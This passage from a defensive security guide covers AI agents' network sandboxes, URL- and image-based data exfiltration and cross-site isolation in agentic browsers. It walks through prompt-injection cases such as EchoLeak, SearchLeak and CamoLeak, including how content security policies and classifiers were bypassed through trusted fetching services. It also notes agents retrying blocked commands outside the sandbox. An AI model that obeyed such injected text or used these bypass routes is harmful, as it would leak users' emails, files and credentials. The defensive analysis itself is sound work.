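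Web search gives the agent another route to the internet. Codex normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent gets stored results rather than contacting live pages. OpenAI requires this mode for its own employees. The stored text can still contain an injected instruction, and Codex defaults to live results if the user gives it full access to the machine.

### Who can widen the list

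Claude Code normally prompts the user at the first request for an unlisted host. If the user chooses "Yes", the host stays available for the rest of the session. A second option saves the permission for future sessions as a WebFetch rule. The sandbox also reads those rules, so permission to fetch pages from a domain also lets shell commands contact that domain.

In auto mode, the model specifies the hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command. Approval opens the hosts for that command only, which limits how long a mistake lasts, but access still depends on a model's judgement. The `strictAllowlist` setting removes that dependence by refusing every unlisted host. It is especially important in the mode that skips permission prompts, where commands can otherwise reach unlisted hosts.

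Administrators can also make their own list the only one that applies. Claude Code does this with the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting, and OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent. In Docker's product, an organisation's rules replace the user's local rules. An administrator should lock the list if the user is not the right person to approve new destinations.

Settings stored in a code repository need care because a stranger may have written them. Once an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory, Claude Code ignores repository settings that would loosen it. Before version 2.1.285, any settings file, including one in a repository, could direct the sandbox's traffic to a different proxy port.

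Developers also have legitimate reasons to loosen the rules. The configuration that OpenAI published for its own staff lets Codex contact services on the developer's computer, access that Codex blocks by default. Developers often need this to test a website they are building, but it may also expose other local services. Codex can instead permit a single local address, which is safer if one is enough.

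### When the restriction does not hold

Some failures start with a setting that gives less protection than its name suggests. In Docker's earlier version, "allowlist mode" permitted all traffic except to destinations on a block list, whereas an allowlist normally blocks everything not on it. Upgrades did not change the saved default policy, so a user could keep the permissive one without noticing. Docker says that new accounts on its newer agent platform deny everything by default, but older accounts keep a default that allows everything. Leaving the same field empty could therefore block or allow all traffic, depending on the account's age.

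Codex has separate switches for network access and for the proxy that applies the domain rules. Turning on the proxy alone leaves the network off. If network access is on without the proxy, commands have unrestricted access to the internet and the domain list has no effect.

Other failures occur when a command runs outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, unless an earlier rule already permits the command. A developer who once allowed a download tool to run without prompts may therefore have allowed it to run without network limits. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. Commands on the separate exclusion list still run outside the sandbox, so an administrator has to review that list as well.

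Replacing the vendor's proxy can also remove protections. If a company sends Claude Code's sandboxed traffic to its own filtering proxy on the same machine, Claude Code's domain list, prompts and internal-address check no longer apply to that traffic, so the company's proxy has to provide them. A sandboxed command can connect to either of Claude Code's two proxy ports, so both need strict rules.

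An address check can also have exceptions that are easy to miss. Docker's earlier proxy checked numeric addresses against a list of blocked ranges, but to improve performance it skipped the check for hosts the user had explicitly allowed. An allowed name that later pointed to an internal address would have passed. A proxy that checks only the first address in a chain of redirects has a similar weakness.

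An operator can find many of these problems by having the agent request an unlisted host through each of its tools and comparing the results with the proxy's log. If a request succeeds but doesn't appear in the log, the tool can bypass the proxy. The agent has to make the request itself, because commands a person types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. Docker has a command that reports whether the current policy would permit an address, which can catch a mistaken rule but can't reveal a tool whose traffic isn't checked against the policy.

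## Controlling links and images that load automatically

A proxy around the agent's sandbox checks only the connections that pass through it. When an application displays the agent's reply, the user's browser may request an image that the reply includes, and a messaging service may fetch a linked page to build a preview. Those requests start on other machines and bypass the proxy, so the operator has to control them where the reply appears.

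### How an address carries data

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user who lives in London asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT answers with a car site link ending in `/car_search/London`. Opening the link tells the site where the user lives, and its owner can read that detail later because websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. In an attack, an injected instruction specifies the host and the private text to put in the address. The text can go in the query, the path or even the host name (Microsoft, 2025), so a filter that examines only the query is not enough.

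A link usually leaks data only when someone clicks it, but images load automatically. Models usually format their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. The application converts the Markdown into a web page, and the browser requests each image as soon as it displays the page. Links can also trigger requests without a click, either when an application generates a preview or when some software prefetches the linked page, loading it in advance so that it opens faster. In all three cases, the host receives the full address even if the user ignores the reply.

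Johann Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI showed little interest at first. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a content security policy.

### Content security policy

A web server sends a content security policy with the page, and the browser enforces it. This is the kind of host list that an expired domain undermined in ForcedLeak. The policy can list permitted hosts separately for each type of content, with those for images under `img-src`. If a reply contains an image from an unlisted host, the browser does not send the request, so the data in the image's address does not reach that host. The rule applies regardless of who chose the address, and the model cannot change it.

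Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only make success less likely. A content security policy is deterministic, but it does not control what the hosts on its list do. The browser checks only the requests it makes itself, so if a listed host then contacts another host, the policy has no effect on that connection. The list of allowed image hosts also does not apply when a person clicks a link, so links need a separate control.

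### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it looks for an answer. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

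Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the researchers got past all of them, as they describe in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links and images from answers | The filter recognised the usual notation but missed other valid forms |
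| A content security policy limited where images could come from | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched outside addresses on request |
| Copilot named the sources behind an answer | The email persuaded Copilot to leave it out |

Copilot wrote an image into its answer with private data in the image's address. The policy would have stopped the theft by blocking the browser from requesting the image directly from the attacker's host, but it allowed the browser to contact the Teams service, which then made the outside request itself. The researchers had already found a similar service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but unlike the Teams service, it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

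Permitting Teams in effect permitted the attacker's server too, because a service that fetches any address it receives can connect a host on the allowlist to every host that isn't on it. Microsoft had good reason to trust Teams, which it owns and which Copilot users already rely on, but it was wrong to treat ownership as enough reason to permit the host.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, gives the flaw a critical score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring, deployed a full fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public information, Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images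 from incoming external content.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. EchoLeak therefore proves that the attack worked on a live product, but not that anyone lost data. Rehberger describes his 2023 report to OpenAI as zero-click, so the claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack needs qualifying. Ravia explains that earlier attacks either required the user to point a chatbot at malicious material or tightly limited what could leak.

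Reddy and Gujral also judge, in a table, that a strict content security policy, a list of permitted URLs, a controlled image-fetching service and human review would each have stopped the leak, but that labelling outside text and monitoring outgoing traffic would not. They ran no experiments to test this. The table also lists using internal sources by default as a defence that would have failed, yet they write in the text that EchoLeak fails "by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email cannot steer Copilot if Copilot never reads it.

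The advice to list only the application's own hosts, without wildcards, is sound but incomplete. The policy that Ravia published had 29 different entries, including several wildcards that covered every host name under Teams, SharePoint or Bing. Replacing those wildcards with exact names would have helped only if Microsoft had also left the service that fetched outside addresses out of the policy.

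### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that used the same weakness in another part of Copilot, Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's email, calendars and files. The victim had to click one link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious domains had little reason to block it.

The attack needed three flaws. Copilot treated the search text in the link as an instruction, so whoever wrote the link could direct the search. Microsoft's software neutralised page code in Copilot's answer only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. Finally, the content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing image service fetched an outside address supplied to it. The exposed data could include emails containing security codes, meeting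 notes and any indexed file the victim had permission to read.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824 dated 4 June, rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim has to act. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5. Microsoft records no exploitation and says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers don't need to do anything. The advisory does not explain the fix.

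In both cases, a filter on Copilot's output missed an image, and a trusted Microsoft service then carried the request past the content security policy. Bing was already on the list that Aim's researchers published in 2025, although neither account establishes whether anyone could have misused the Bing service then. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by fixing the specific problem and looking for variants, but it evidently did not find this one.

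Varonis advises security teams to treat any allowlisted host that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for data to leave. It also advises developers to sanitize output as it is displayed, because a filter that runs on the finished answer is too late to stop anything that loads while the answer is still being written.

A listed host can leak data without contacting any other host. The email application Superhuman allowed images from Google's document host, which also runs Google Forms. Willison (2026) reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that an injected instruction could therefore put the contents of dozens of emails into an image address that submitted them to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it. Anyone reviewing an image list should check whether any service on each host forwards or stores what it receives, and who can read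 the stored data.

### OpenAI's exact-URL check

A list of hosts does not cover the rest of the address, where the private data usually goes. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a check on the whole address. OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it.

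Suppose a user in Leeds asks about a new bridge, and ChatGPT is about to load one of these invented addresses.

| Address | In the crawler's record? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://news.example/harbour-bridge` | Yes | Load automatically |
| `https://news.example/harbour-bridge?town=Leeds` | No | Try another source or ask the user |

The first address is the public address of an article, so the software finds a match and ChatGPT loads the page. The model composed the second address by adding the user's town. This address may open the same article, but the crawler has never seen it, so the software treats it as unverified. The software can tell the agent to find another source. Otherwise, it shows the user the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation. The user can see the town and decide whether to share it. A list of trusted sites would treat the two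 addresses alike, because both are on `news.example`.

OpenAI also objects to site lists because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that users learn to ignore them.

The exact-URL check causes some warnings too. The record may not include a page that went online a few minutes ago or the results of an unusual search. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to sites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to catalogue their pages.

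OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URLs it fetches. A page that passes may still contain false information or an injected instruction. That instruction could lead the agent to send the data another way, such as by email, which the check does not cover.

### What still leaks

Rehberger calls the measure a significant improvement but not a complete solution. In his review of OpenAI's paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he explains that an agent can still reveal small amounts of information through which public addresses it visits. OpenAI acknowledges this leak in the paper. It matters most when the secret is short. Rehberger suggests reusing a stored copy of a page for a few minutes, or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. He had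 not recently tested whether OpenAI already does either.

He also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or use it. OpenAI added an earlier safeguard, `url_safe`, in December 2023, but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps. Researchers found ways around it, and Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one that OpenAI learned of in October 2024. OpenAI strengthened the safeguard around August 2025, five months before it published its explanation.

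Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, a rule that needs no crawler. But an attacker may have supplied those addresses. Ayush Paul found that the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, which let a hostile site provide the addresses. Paul used this flaw to extract a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links.

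Willison also identified a risk for developers who use the tool in their own products. The tool accepts any address in a user message, and many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into that message. The tool then treats a stranger's link as if the user had typed it. Developers can avoid this by keeping outside text out of user messages or by setting the tool's optional list of permitted domains.

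When a vendor's server fetches a URL, only the vendor can check the address before the request goes out. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that sent private data from OpenAI's own servers. Neither a content security policy in the user's browser nor a company's firewall could have stopped it, because the request did not go through either one.

### Link previews and other displays

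Each place where a reply appears may load links and images differently. If an agent answers through a chat service such as Slack or Telegram, its security also depends on how that service previews links. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that the agent platform OpenClaw was exposed by default on Telegram. If an injected instruction made the agent send a link containing private data, the preview request immediately delivered that data to the linked server.

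OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews for Telegram. Developers who post to Slack can turn them off for their own application's messages, as Willison (2024) notes. Links that other people post in the same channel can still have previews. PromptArmor runs a public test page that shows whether an agent's message triggered a preview and what data the request contained. Because the results come only from people who chose to run the test, they can confirm a weakness in one setup but can't show how common it is.

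Email can bypass an image policy in the same way. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The messages went only to the user's inbox, but opening one loaded external images, and the requests for those images could leak download links that gave access to the user's files. The inventory of sinks should therefore list each application that displays the agent's output, including notifications and mobile apps.

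### Comparing the options

An operator can remove the automatic request, limit what it carries or ask a person first.

| Option | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No remote images | Leaks through images in the reply | Outside photos, charts and logos disappear |
| A fetching service that strips data | Direct requests from the user's browser to image hosts | The operator has to run and secure another service, and some images stop loading |
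| Link previews off | Requests by the messaging service before a click | Links appear without titles or pictures |
| Exact-URL check | Automatic visits to newly composed addresses | It needs a large independent record, and it interrupts some legitimate visits |
| User confirmation | Requests that the user recognises as wrong | It slows the work, and people stop reading frequent prompts |

Turning off remote images is the simplest choice and hard to get wrong. Google did this in Gemini, and its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* says that EchoLeak's image route does not apply there as a result. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat that used GitHub's own infrastructure to get past its content security policy and leak private source code. GitHub responded to the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.6, by disabling all images in the chat. Programmers lost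 little, because they mostly need text and code. A shopping assistant without product photos would be much less useful, although its developer could still display photos from the shop's own catalogue.

An operator can keep some outside images by using a service that fetches them on the browser's behalf, such as GitHub's Camo. As SecurityWeek explains, GitHub replaces each outside image address in a file with a Camo address that includes a signature, and Camo fetches the image only if GitHub signed the address. This prevents an outsider from making Camo fetch an arbitrary address. CamoLeak shows that the design can still fail, and an operator who builds such a service badly will recreate the Teams problem.

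Reddy and Gujral recommend removing query parameters from URLs, but private text can also be in the path or host name, and removing the query will break images whose hosts require it. A safer version fetches only images that the operator has selected in advance, and the model refers to each by a short label. This works for a fixed catalogue but not for open browsing. The service also has to refuse internal addresses, as the sandbox proxy does.

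Turning off previews has very little downside and should be the default for any agent that has private data and posts to a chat service, but it does not make the links safe to click. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious, although reputation feeds can miss new domains.

The exact-URL check suits an agent that has to browse freely and so can't be limited to a short list. Few operators can crawl the whole web, so most will depend on a vendor's check. A smaller company can apply the same rule to a record it already has. For example, its support agent could link only to addresses that appear in the company's published help pages. The agent must not be able to add to the record, because an address it composed could then pass the check.

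User confirmation works best for actions that are rare and easy to judge. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges the inconvenience but considers this approach very effective against leaks and unintended actions. A long, unfamiliar link is harder to judge because private data in it may not be readable. Asking users to approve every image would be even worse, since one reply may contain several.

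People with especially sensitive accounts can choose stricter limits. OpenAI now offers ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing network requests to block the last stage of a data theft (Willison, 2026). It is available on eligible free and paid personal accounts.

The company needs only two of these measures for the sales assistant, whose replies appear in a salesperson's browser. It can remove remote images, and it can show links as plain text with the full address visible unless they exactly match an address on the company's own website. The salesperson can still copy any other address when a customer's enquiry requires it. If the company later connects the assistant to Slack, it should turn off link previews before the first message, because Slack may turn a plain-text address back into a link.

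## Keeping websites apart when the agent drives a browser

Besides writing links and images, an agent that drives a browser can type into forms, press buttons and open pages where the user is already signed in. If every site in the task is genuine and permitted, a list of allowed destinations blocks nothing. The danger is that the agent carries data or instructions from one site to another, which browsers normally stop web pages from doing.

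### What the same-origin policy does

An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port that identifies a website to a browser. `https://shop.example` and `https://bank.example` are different origins. Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, a script on one origin cannot read another origin's pages or its cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Even if the shop is malicious, its scripts cannot read the bank balance shown in another tab. The rule also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

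The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent acts more like a user. It reads a page, the model chooses an action, and the browser carries it out with the user's cookies. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that agents have privileges across origins, so the policy does not bind them, and that agents built as browser extensions inherit every session the user has open. People also copy text between tabs, but unlike agents, they rarely do so because of instructions in a stranger's product review.

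Instructions, as well as data, can cross between sites. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an agent only to read and summarise a page, but a note on the page steers the agent to a consent screen at a second origin. The paper finds that browser agents approve access that was not part of the task. The browser does not block this attack because no script crosses between origins.

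Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) frequently moved data between origins in violation of the policy, even when nobody was attacking them. Users want some of this movement. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket on a grocer's site has to copy text from one to the other, so a browser can't apply the policy to agents unchanged.

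### Trail of Bits' analysis and its proposed rule

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes the company's successful attacks on several agentic browsers. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state; the third-party servers that run the model; the browsing origins, which are the sites the user visits, each with its own private data; and the external network, which is everything else, including attackers' pages.

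A tool that moves data between zones without enough control causes one of four kinds of violation.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a page or PDF that a stranger wrote |
| CTX_IN | From a browsing origin into the chat | The agent reads the user's account page |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat into a browsing origin | The agent signs the user in to a site |
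| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the external network | The agent makes a web request |

Injection alone can mislead the user. The researchers used a document to make one agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT lets an attacker extract the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well exposes the user's accounts, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN covers a harm outside the trifecta. In one demonstration, a page made the agent silently sign the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

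Trail of Bits compares the theft of account data to cross-site request forgery, an old flaw in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's cookies. Web developers have largely contained that flaw, and the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to protect against data theft through agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, and only to the listed origin if there was one. It could make no requests if there were two or more, because the software cannot tell which origin influenced the model. Web search returns text from many sites, so the agent could use it only while the list was empty.

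Ordinary software can easily enforce the rule without having to detect an attack, but the rule prevents the agent from reading one site and then opening another. It also doesn't separate people who write on the same site. In another demonstration, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to extract the user's contact names or parts of other messages. Under the rule, an agent that had read only Instagram could still make requests to Instagram, so a stranger's message could still lead it to misuse the user's account there.

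Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. For now, it recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. Wang and colleagues have built an enforcement mechanism, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. They report that it enforces the policy, preserves usefulness and slows the browser only slightly.

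### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven named products in late January and early February 2026. They built pages on two domains, each with a different statement about the animals that a fictional Alice likes, and asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, for example, the agent had read the embedded page that mentioned horses. The researchers also asked the agents to type into text boxes and to follow a simple instruction on a page.

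The researchers recorded a behaviour if an agent showed it in at least one attempt, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times. The results therefore show what each agent did at least once, but not how often. A "no" may mean that the model declined an action the software would have allowed.

| Product | Reads an embedded page from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page for the user | Obeyed the test page |
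|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to enter Agent Mode | After permission to enter Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
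| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read content from another origin and type into a page. A successful injection could use both abilities to move data between sites. Edge read other tabs without asking, but could not act on a page. Firefox was the most restrictive. It gave the model only the outer page's text, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise the page.

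Every product could access the signed-in user's version of a page, but Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the researchers switched it to "logged in", a setting that then persists. Otherwise it loaded a generic version. When logged in, Atlas could also read a password that the page displayed as dots, as could Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to all domains, so it could also run its own code inside any page, which the researchers consider the most dangerous capability an agent might have.

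The researchers completed the data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. A page obtained text from an embedded page of another origin, and an embedded page obtained text from the page containing it. The second case is more worrying because sites already keep most secrets out of embedded frames, but an advertisement could take content from the page that displays it. The test used a simplified injection on the researchers' own pages, so it is weak evidence of how easily a stranger could deceive Atlas in practice. The models in Chrome, Claude and Comet refused the basic instruction, and the researchers did not look for a more persuasive one. They conclude that protection between sites in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

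Memory caused a separate problem that did not require injection. When the researchers asked Comet near the end of the tests what animals Alice liked, it combined statements from several pages and past conversations. If an agent summarises a phishing page that imitates the user's bank, it might recognise the fraud at the time but still give out the page's false phone number weeks later, when the number's origin is no longer clear.

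The researchers gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. According to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity also declined, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's objection is largely irrelevant because the study is about what happens after an injection succeeds, and OpenAI itself considers a full solution to injection unlikely.

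The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's online advice is slightly milder. They urge caution in general and particularly with Claude for Chrome, which they tested with its "Act without asking" setting on. According to Constantin, that setting raises the severity of the extension's unchecked-click flaw from high to critical, because the agent then reads the user's data silently.

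Vendors' disclosures don't always include safety test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no agent-specific safety evaluation or third-party testing for Comet, which it describes as running without approval steps once a task begins.

### Google's design for Chrome, step by step

Google has published the most detailed design for keeping origins apart. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that agents must work across sites but tries to limit each task to the sites it needs.

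1. The user describes a task, and the main model, called the planner, proposes sites to use.
2. A gating function that sees no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The planner may see pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, the agent may also click and type. The browser withholds content from all other origins, including embedded frames.
3. Before each action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, without the page's unfiltered text, so a page cannot address it directly. If it vetoes an action, the planner tries again or, after repeated failures, returns control to the user.
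4. If the agent wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks that the origin is relevant. The same critic checks when a page moves to a new origin by itself. Ordinary software also restricts any address the model has written to known, public URLs.
5. The user must confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

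A separate classifier checks every page for injected instructions while the agent works.

The design's best feature is that the browser can withhold content before the model sees it. A planner that never receives the bank's page cannot leak it, even if an attacker controls the planner. The design is weaker at judging which sites are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google does not explain how Chrome makes this judgement or how well it withstands malicious input.

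The critic has a similar trade-off. Hiding the page from the critic protects it from injected text, but the critic may then approve an action that fits the task and is wrong only in a detail on the page. The design also limits where a leak can go without stopping all movement between sites, since data from any readable origin may pass to any writable origin in the same task.

### What shipped and what changed in 2026

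Parker wrote that the first version would track only the read-writable set. That may explain why Chrome read embedded pages from other origins in the Washington tests. However, those tests covered ordinary questions about a page as well as auto browse, the feature that carries out tasks.

Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026 and suggested using it for tasks such as comparing airline and hotel prices. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder. By October, Google had extended it to subscribers in India, on computers and Android phones, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*.

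Berschadski (2026) described the system again in August in *Future Mode Part 2*. The critic, the limit to relevant origins and the approval steps all remain, and Chrome's browsing history now marks background pages the agent visited. He does not mention a separate read-only set, so an operator should not assume that Chrome enforces one. For companies, Chrome can apply an employee's access limits to the agent. This keeps the agent within the employee's rights, but prompt injection usually exploits rights the employee does have.

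Google is more cautious in its help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, than in its design papers. It says the agent can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. Chrome aims to ask for confirmation before the agent submits forms, changes data or sends messages, and may hand the final step of a payment to the user. Google states that these safeguards don't guarantee protection. It calls monitoring the most important way to reduce the risk, but users save less time by delegating a task if they have to watch all of it.

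Also in August, according to the trade-press writer Callahan, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks at the Black Hat conference on five browser agents, including Gemini, Claude and Atlas. The attacks needed only a visit to a compromised page. Callahan does not establish which of Chrome's layers failed, but his account is a reason not to treat Chrome's design as proven.

In November, Google engineers proposed a more explicit form of site permission. They want to adapt WebDriver BiDi, a browser-control protocol for automated software testing, for AI agents. It currently gives whoever uses it almost unlimited control of the browser. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes a "restricted session" in which an agent starts with only default permissions and must request more. An access list would name the origins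 the agent may visit, the commands it may send and the browser events it may receive, everywhere or in particular tabs. The user could revoke a permission or pause the session, and the browser could mark the tabs under the agent's control.

In the proposal's example, the user lets an agent look for products on a shopping site but bars it from an outside payment site, according to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026). The engineers acknowledge that the system cannot distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data. An agent with permission to click on a site could press either. The proposal is at an early stage, and Google has not decided whether to add it to Chrome.

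### Choosing how much of the browser to hand over

Operators can act before vendors settle these designs. Their main options differ in what they keep from the agent and which tasks they rule out.

| Choice | What it keeps from the agent | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, logged-out profile | The user's sessions, open tabs and history | Reading email, checking orders, finding members' prices |
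| Site permissions for each task | Every site not on the task's list | Open-ended research on sites nobody can name in advance |
| Read-only origins | The ability to click and type | Booking, buying, filling in forms, and often searching within a site |
| Browser in the cloud | Sessions and tabs on the user's own device | Unattended work in the user's accounts, and sites that only the user's network can reach |
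| No browser agent | The whole browser | All automated browsing |

A logged-out profile is the best default because it does not depend on anyone's judgement about relevance. If the agent opens the bank's address, it sees the public sign-in page. The protection weakens as soon as the user signs in to an account in that profile, so it makes sense to sign in to one account, finish the task and clear the profile. Some developer tools already offer this separation. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* describes a separate profile as the default, but it also introduces an option that connects a coding agent to the user's live session without another sign-in. This is convenient for debugging a page behind a login, but it removes the separation.

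Site permissions suit repeated work in known accounts, such as collecting invoices from three suppliers. They are weaker on sites where strangers can post, as the Instagram demonstration shows. Read-only access suits monitoring and summaries, but an injected instruction can still alter the summary, and each page request can still carry data in its URL unless another control checks it.

A cloud browser separates the agent from the user's device, but the browser's operator then holds the browsing data. Google's Gemini Spark agent can use either the user's Chrome or a remote browser. In the remote browser, the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over, and the agent can then reach any account the user opens there. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel may not end a Spark task, because the agent may continue in the remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press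 Stop in Spark's text box.

Avoiding browser agents is often reasonable for banking, medical records and administrator accounts. The operator can still automate part of the work with a tool built for one service, such as one that only downloads statements. Trail of Bits also recommends splitting broad browser tools into narrow ones like this, but notes that an agent might need dozens of them.

### Two shops and an open bank tab

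Suppose a user asks an agent which of two shops sells a particular kettle for less. The user is signed in to a bank in another tab. A review on the first shop's page contains an injected instruction to collect the user's financial details, and the model accepts it.

| Design | Can the agent compare the prices? | Can it reach the bank account? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent in the user's profile | Yes | Yes, and it can type what it finds into either shop's page |
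| Separate, logged-out profile | Yes, at public prices | No, it sees only the bank's sign-in page |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Only if the user supplies both pages | No, once it has read a shop's page |
| Chrome's full design | Yes | Only if the relevance check fails and the user confirms, or if the user shared the bank tab |
| Session restricted to the two shops | Yes | No |
| Read-only access to the two shops | Yes, if it can open the product pages directly | No |
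| Browser in the cloud | Yes, at public prices | No, unless the user signs in there |
| No browser agent | No, the user compares them | No |

Under Trail of Bits' rule, once the agent has read the first shop's page, it can make requests only to that shop. If the user opens both product pages and attaches them, the agent can compare the text and answer the question, but it cannot make any further requests, so it cannot buy the kettle.

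Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that a user can share up to 10 open tabs in addition to the current one, and the planner can use any page shared in that session. It is therefore safer to start from one of the shops' tabs and not share the bank's. Signing out of the bank ends the login there, but closing its tab may not, because cookies can keep the user signed in.

Both the restricted session and Chrome's design would still let the agent act on the shops' own pages. If the user is signed in there with a saved card, an injected instruction could direct the agent to place an unwanted order, and a confirmation before purchase would be the only remaining check. With the logged-out profile, the agent can't use the shop accounts or the bank account. This task needs only public prices, so being logged out loses nothing unless one of the shops offers members a discount.

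## Limiting credentials and proving who is on each end

An agent can compare prices without logging in, but it needs an account to collect a company's invoices or read its files. It then has to carry a credential, such as a password or token. On each connection, the agent must verify that the host is the intended service, and the service must verify that the caller is an agent it is meant to admit. A TLS certificate confirms only that the host controls its domain name. Most credentials prove even less about the caller, because a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. If the agent sends one to the wrong host, whoever runs that host can use it to access the account on the real service.

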